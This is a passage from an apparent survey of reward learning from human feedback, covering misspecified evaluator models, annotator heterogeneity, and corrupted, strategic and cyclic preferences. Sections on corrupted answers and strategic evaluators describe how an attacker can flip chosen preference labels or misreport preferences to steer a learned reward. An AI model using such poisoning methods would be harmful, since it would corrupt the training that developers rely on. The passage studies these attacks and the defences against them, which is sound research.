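No model of human behaviour will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this for learners that infer a reward from demonstrations instead of comparisons.

A small error in the assumed model of a demonstrator can provably lead to a large error in the inferred reward. For any dataset of continuous actions and any assumed model, there is a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half the largest error possible. The construction is artificial because the demonstrator has to deviate from the model at precisely the actions in the data. In one example, the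 demonstrator becomes a billion times more likely to act within a tiny interval around the single observed action, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001.

Hong and colleagues then exclude such cases by assuming that the logarithm of each action's probability is a smoothly curved, concave function of the reward parameters, with curvature of at least c. On average over datasets,

squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) · KL(real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour).

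The length example meets this condition. The divergence between the evaluators' answers and the model's is 0.031, and c is about 0.24 over the relevant range. The bound on the squared error is therefore 0.254, and the actual squared error is 0.5² = 0.25. The evaluators' deviation from the model would be hard to notice, but the error in the reward, though bounded, is large enough to reverse the developer's choice. The bound is much weaker where the logistic curve is flat. At a gap of 5, c is 0.0066, and the same divergence would allow an error of about 3.

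The experiments tested whether natural biases behave like the smooth cases. In three small grid worlds, the learner inferred the value of a distant goal from the behaviour of a simulated demonstrator. The demonstrator could also stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1, and moves went astray 30% of the time. Some demonstrators underestimated this risk and others cared too little about later rewards, but the learner assumed they were close to optimal. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The same was true in Lunar Lander, a game in which the learner inferred the position of a landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engines or were still learning to play.

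To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings, then gave the learner a series of models of the players that moved step by step from near-optimal play to this policy. The inferred reward improved as the models did, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number in each task, and a reward model for language has thousands or billions.

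*Human irrationality* (2021) compared the effect of human irrationality on reward inference with the effect of ignoring it. When the learner knew how the simulated human was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made inference worse and sometimes better. When the learner wrongly assumed the standard noise model, the harm was far greater than any of these differences. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away, and the learner concludes that the nearby reward is almost as good. These results suggest that better models of evaluators are worth the effort, even if they are imperfect.

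### Evaluators who differ from one another

Most datasets pool answers from many people. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume that everyone has the same underlying reward but that some people apply it more consistently than others. An annotator with characteristics x prefers A to B with probability

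σ( s(x) · (r(A) − r(B)) ).

The consistency s(x) is the reciprocal of the temperature in the previous section. It is high for a careful annotator, zero for one who guesses and negative for one who tends to pick the worse response. The method alternates between fitting the reward and fitting the consistencies, since each is easy to fit when the other is fixed. It then calculates a confidence interval for every reward, which is wider than usual because it also accounts for uncertainty in the consistencies.

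Liu and colleagues applied this to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators from 75 countries. People somewhat familiar with language models had a consistency 0.20 above the baseline group's, and people who weren't sure whether they had used one were 0.08 below the baseline. The 95% interval for the first figure, 0.196 to 0.210, is probably too narrow because the method treats answers as independent, although each person gave about 28.

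They also used the intervals for pessimistic selection. A language model wrote up to 128 answers to each of 805 prompts, and the learner picked either the answer with the highest estimated reward or the one with the highest lower bound. A separate reward model scored the chosen answers.

| Answers to choose from | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
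| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

Pessimism helped every time, and in 17 of 20 cases when Liu and colleagues included three variants with extra penalties. But the gain is at most 6 points, while scores in both columns fall by about 50 points between 40 and 128 answers, so most of the over-optimisation remains. The test also doesn't include a pessimistic learner that ignores differences between annotators, so we can't tell from it how much modelling those differences contributed.

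Assuming a shared reward can do harm if people have different values. Suppose two-thirds of annotators like jokes and one-third dislike them just as much, and the dislike is common in a group the model can identify. The model can fit the data by giving jokes a positive reward and the group a negative consistency. It would then treat the group's dislike of jokes as further evidence that jokes are good.

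*BA-DPO* proves that a single policy can't represent the differences between annotators' biases, however well it is fitted, because the policy's input doesn't identify the annotator. If annotators differ in their values, the developer has to either give people different policies or decide how to weigh their values in a shared one.

### Choosing whom to ask

When evaluators differ in consistency, a learner can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues have the learner calculate how accurate its belief is likely to be after an answer from each available teacher, then ask the teacher who would improve it most. They found that the best choice is often a less consistent teacher.

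This follows from the formula for the information one answer provides about the size of a reward gap, s²p(1 − p), where s is the teacher's consistency and p is the chance of picking the better response. For a gap of 2, a teacher with a consistency of 1 provides 0.105 units of information. A teacher with a consistency of 4 provides 0.0054, about a twentieth as much, because they almost never make the mistakes that reveal how close the responses are.

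The more consistent teacher is better for learning which response is preferable. If the learner knows that the gap is 2 but not its direction, an answer from that teacher gives 1.00 bits of information, compared with 0.47 from the less consistent one. A sensible learner would therefore tend to ask the more consistent teacher first and the other later.

Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every teacher's consistency and that all mistakes follow the logistic curve. Mistakes caused by inattention don't follow it. A teacher who always recognises the better response but clicks at random a tenth of the time picks the worse response in 5% of comparisons, regardless of the reward gap between the two responses. A learner that assumes logistic errors and a consistency of 1 would estimate every gap at about 2.9.

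### Noise that depends on the question

People are also less consistent on some questions than on others. An error in the temperature mostly leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if it is the same everywhere, as the previous section explained, but it can reverse the ranking if it varies by topic.

Suppose a change to a model improves its medical answers by 3 points and makes its jokes 1.5 points worse. If users ask for both equally often, the change is worth 0.75 points on average. Evaluators find medical answers hard to judge, so their temperature is 3 on those and 1 on jokes. A learner that assumes a temperature of 1 throughout estimates the medical improvement at 1 point, so it values the change at −0.25 points and rejects it.

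More comparisons can't separate the size of a gap from the amount of noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves this for a model in which each response has its own average reward r and its own standard deviation s. The remedy is to ask about single responses too. Evaluators say whether a response clears each of two fixed thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, and the two proportions determine both unknowns:

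z₁ = (r − τ₁)/s and z₂ = (r − τ₂)/s,

where z₁ and z₂ are the points on the normal curve that match the proportions. If the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good", and 84% of people call a response acceptable while 50% call it good, then r = 1 and s = 1. If 98% call it acceptable and 50% call it good, r is still 1 but s is about 0.5. Simulations confirmed that the method recovers both quantities. With real people, it would depend on everyone meaning roughly the same thing by "good".

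### Corrupted answers

Random label errors have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons after swapping between 0% and 50% of the labels. With 10% swapped, accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. The smaller model, which has 86 million parameters, kept its accuracy above 61% with 30% swapped.

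The average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive to wrong labels than accuracy was. It halved when 16% of labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger, 2-billion-parameter model. Privacy noise causes the same shrinkage when the fit doesn't account for it. A developer who checks only accuracy could easily miss this shrinkage, even though it changes the balance between the reward and the KL penalty.

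Deliberate corruption can do much more damage than random errors with the same number of flips. In the example with humour and detail, 40 of the 400 comparisons bear on humour. Flipping 10% of all the answers at random would reverse about four of those 40. An attacker who chooses which 40 answers to flip can reverse all of them, which changes the estimated weight on humour from 0.8 to −0.8. The coverage penalty stays the same because it doesn't depend on the answers.

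Defences usually assume a limit on the number of flipped labels. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier work on fixed data dealt mainly with random noise, and proposes versions of direct preference optimisation for a limited number of flips, which an attacker may choose. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) covers online learning. Its attacker sees each honest answer before deciding whether to flip it, and the learner can't repeat a question to check the answer.

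Even a good defence leaves an error that more data can't remove. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) considers several agents learning together when an attacker controls a fraction ε of the data. If the data cover every policy, the error caused by the attack is roughly proportional to ε. With weaker coverage, it is proportional to √ε. Ignoring constants, an attacker who controls 1% of the data causes an error of 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

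### Strategic evaluators

Some evaluators may misreport their preferences to influence the policy. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that an earlier pessimistic method for several evaluators is vulnerable to such misreporting. The method chooses the policy with the highest average reward. In the paper's example, one evaluator has weights (1, 0) on two features and the other has (0, 1). The policy can write response A, with features (½, ½), or response B, with features (¾, 0).

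If both evaluators are honest, A has an average reward of 0.5 and B has 0.375, so the method picks A. The first evaluator gets 0.5 from A but would get 0.75 from B. By answering as if their weights were (1, −1), this evaluator lowers A's apparent average to 0.25, and the method picks B. Pessimism doesn't help, because the false answers fit the noise model perfectly. In the worst case, one strategic evaluator can reduce the average reward from nearly the highest possible to nearly zero.

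A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. According to a classic theorem about voting, such a method must either follow one fixed person or choose between two fixed options. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this theorem to prove that any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best average reward, where k is the number of evaluators.

Their own method keeps the gain from lying small rather than eliminating it. It fits a separate reward for each evaluator, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses the policy with the highest value under the least favourable median that the confidence sets allow. Suppose five evaluators have weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 on some feature. If the fifth reports a weight of 10 instead, the average rises from 0.4 to about 2.3, but the median stays at 0.4.

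The protection requires policies that can vary each feature independently, and data from each evaluator that cover every policy, not only the best one. The error bound is of order

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per evaluator. With 10 features and 100 evaluators, the first term is about 0.32. Getting the second term down to the same size would take about a million comparisons from each person. The median also ignores strong feelings. If three people have a weight of 0.1 and two have a weight of −1, the median is 0.1, although the average is −0.34.

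### Preferences that no reward can represent

A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member is consistent. Suppose a third of evaluators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. No reward function can score A above B, B above C, and C above A.

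Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the learned reward then depends on which pairs are in the data. If evaluators compare only A with B and B with C, a Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead of B, and B ahead of C, by 0.69 each. It therefore predicts that 80% of people will prefer A to C, when only 33% do. With enough data, a pessimistic learner would be confident in this prediction, since the two comparisons together determine the difference between A and C. Leaving out a different pair would rank B or C first.

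Game-based methods learn the probability that evaluators prefer one response to another, instead of a reward. In Nash learning, two policies compete to write the preferred response, and the solution is a policy that no other policy beats on average. If evaluators are split equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, this policy writes each response a third of the time. If the split is 40%, 35% and 25%, it writes A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%.

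Pásztor and colleagues let the players move in turn. The leader writes a response, then the follower sees it and tries to write one that people prefer to it. With the unequal shares, the leader always writes A, which wins at least 40% of the time against any reply. The follower answers A with C, C with B and B with A. A user who keeps rejecting responses therefore sees all three within three attempts. With equal shares, users reach their favourite after two attempts on average, compared with three if a policy picks at random each time. In experiments on language models with up to 8 billion parameters, the follower did better than reward-based and Nash methods, while the leader did about as well as the Nash policy.

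In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) apply pessimism to this setting. They build a confidence set of preference functions and choose the policy with the best worst-case result across all opponents and all functions in the set, with KL penalties on both the policy and its opponent. The error shrinks as 1/√n, but only if the data cover the best policy against every possible opponent. Ye and colleagues doubt that real data meet this condition. They cite an experiment in which training made responses, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as they were under the original model.

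They also trained both kinds of model on the same data, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On reasoning questions, the preference model was right 94.8% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model 87.8%. On chat and safety, the two were within 2 points of each other. The result favours preference models but isn't evidence of cycles, since a model that reads both responses together may just be better at spotting the mistake in one of them.

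*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less radical method, which converges to the right answer if the developer has either the right preference model or the right reference policy, the one that generated the responses. But the method does not correct for evaluators who prefer the wrong thing. If 57% of them pick the longer response, a preference model will learn to favor length.

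### Rewards that the data cannot separate

Even when evaluators are honest and fit the noise model, their comparisons may leave several rewards equally plausible. Suppose every comparison is between a long, correct answer and a short, wrong one, and the long one is 2 points better. The data determine that the weights on length and correctness sum to 2, but not how that total is divided between them. The weights could be 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or anything in between, however many comparisons the developer collects.

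Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the set of rewards that fit the feedback the feasible set. They choose the action whose worst-case loss over the whole set is smallest, whereas most methods pick one reward from the set arbitrarily and treat it as true. They also report that worst-case loss, which shows whether the feedback is good enough for the intended use. If neither weight can be negative, a long, correct answer is the safe choice in this example, because it is worth 2 points more than a short, wrong one under every feasible reward, while a short, correct answer might be worth nothing extra.

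The feasible set depends on how the learner interprets the feedback. Suppose evaluators prefer one trajectory to another 73% of the time, and the learner has to estimate the difference in their total reward, which can't exceed 4. If the learner assumes only that the preferred trajectory is at least as good, the difference could be anything from 0 to 4, so the best estimate is 2, with an error of at most 2. If the learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature of 1, the difference must be 1, and the worst-case error is zero.

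But if the evaluators' temperature is really 3, the true difference is 3. The cautious estimate is off by 1, which is within its stated limit. The Bradley–Terry estimate is off by 2, although the method guaranteed zero error.
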